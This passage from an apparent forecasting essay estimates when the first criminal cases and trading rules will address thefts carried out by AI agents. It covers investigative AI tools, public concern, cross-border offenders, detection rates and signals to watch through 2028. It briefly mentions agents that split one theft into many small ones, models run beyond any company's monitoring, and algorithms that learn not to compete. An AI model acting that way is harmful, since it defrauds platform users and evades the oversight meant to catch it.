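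Enforcers will have AI tools too, and these could shorten the slowest parts of an investigation, such as reading phone, bank and email records. If such tools brought every first case forward by a year, the starting estimates for the end of 2028 would rise by 12 to 15 points and those for 2031 by 4 to 7. The estimates in the table include only a small effect from the tools for now, because no agency has published evidence that they have sped up its cases. The tools also can't make a witness cooperate or bring a trial forward, and a shrinking agency may use them mainly to replace lost staff.

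The public is more concerned about AI than it ever was about spoofing or wheat futures, and such concern can speed up a response when regulators already have a law they can use. Italy's privacy regulator, for example, used the EU's existing data protection law to block ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release.

A strong public reaction to an AI-driven market crash might add 10 to 15 points to the chance of a specific rule by the end of 2031. It would add little by the end of 2028, because even an alarmed regulator has to consult before making a rule. General worry about AI is weaker evidence that such a rule is coming. Voters may care more about jobs or children's use of chatbots, and legislators could respond with laws that don't address trading, as the EU AI Act mostly doesn't. In the study by Hail and colleagues, even scandals were associated with only a modestly higher chance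 of new regulation.

AI agents can also work from anywhere. A thief can rent an agent in one country, run it from a second and steal from a program with users around the world. This would lower the 2028 estimate for the first case by perhaps only five points, because one careless thief within reach of a willing prosecutor is enough. Working enforcement depends on ordinary offenders expecting to be caught, so if most of the thefts came from countries that don't extradite suspects, the chance of reaching that stage by the end of 2036 could halve.

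AI's effect on detection is the hardest to judge. AI companies keep records of what their customers' agents do, much as bookmakers keep records of bets, and a company worried about its reputation has some reason to report a thief. But a criminal can run a model on his own computers, where no company can monitor it, and an agent can split one theft into many small ones.

The two main stages could move in opposite directions. If each theft has an independent chance p of leading to a charge, the chance of at least one charge after N thefts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. After ten thefts with p at 14 percent, that chance is 78 percent. After a hundred thefts with p at only 2 percent, it is 87 percent. AI could therefore bring the first case sooner while making each offender much less likely to be charged, so a quick first case would be weaker evidence about the state of enforcement than it was in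 earlier markets.

### What to watch until the end of 2028

A period without any case would lower the forecast only modestly. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to the three rates in the reference class table. At the start, the chance of a first case within three years is 44 percent. After two years with no case, the slowest rate becomes more likely, and the chance of a first case in the next three years falls to 38 percent.

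A forecaster can also look accurate by always predicting that nothing will happen. Fan and colleagues found that 74 percent of Polymarket's yes-or-no markets ended in "No", so a high rate of correct calls is weak evidence that prices gave warning of the events that did happen. A fairer test is to write down probabilities for several dates, as in the table, and score all of them later.

Some observations would change the estimates much more:

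- **A formal proposal for a rule on AI in trading.** If the United States, the EU and Britain have all proposed nothing by the end of 2027, the chance of a rule in force a year later should fall to about 5 percent. A proposal from the CFTC by the middle of 2027 would raise it to around 50 percent.
- **The appeal over Avraham Eisenberg's acquittal.** If the court restores the wire fraud verdict, prosecutors will have a much easier charge to bring against people who use agents to drain platforms without terms of service. That would add about five points to the estimate for a first theft case.
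- **The wording of charges in crypto thefts.** Investigators who seize a suspect's computer can see whether an agent wrote the attack. If several indictments describe other tools in detail and none mentions an agent, agents are probably doing less of the stealing than the tests suggest.
- **The legal basis of the first sanction for uninstructed harm.** A fine for weak controls would show that existing rules reach some of this conduct. It would do little about algorithms that learn not to compete.
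- **A published detection rate.** Blockchains make it possible to count thefts and the money they took. If researchers compared that count with the number of charges, they could show whether the rate is closer to 2 percent or to the 14 to 28 percent estimated for insider trading before takeovers. No other observation would tell us as much about working enforcement.
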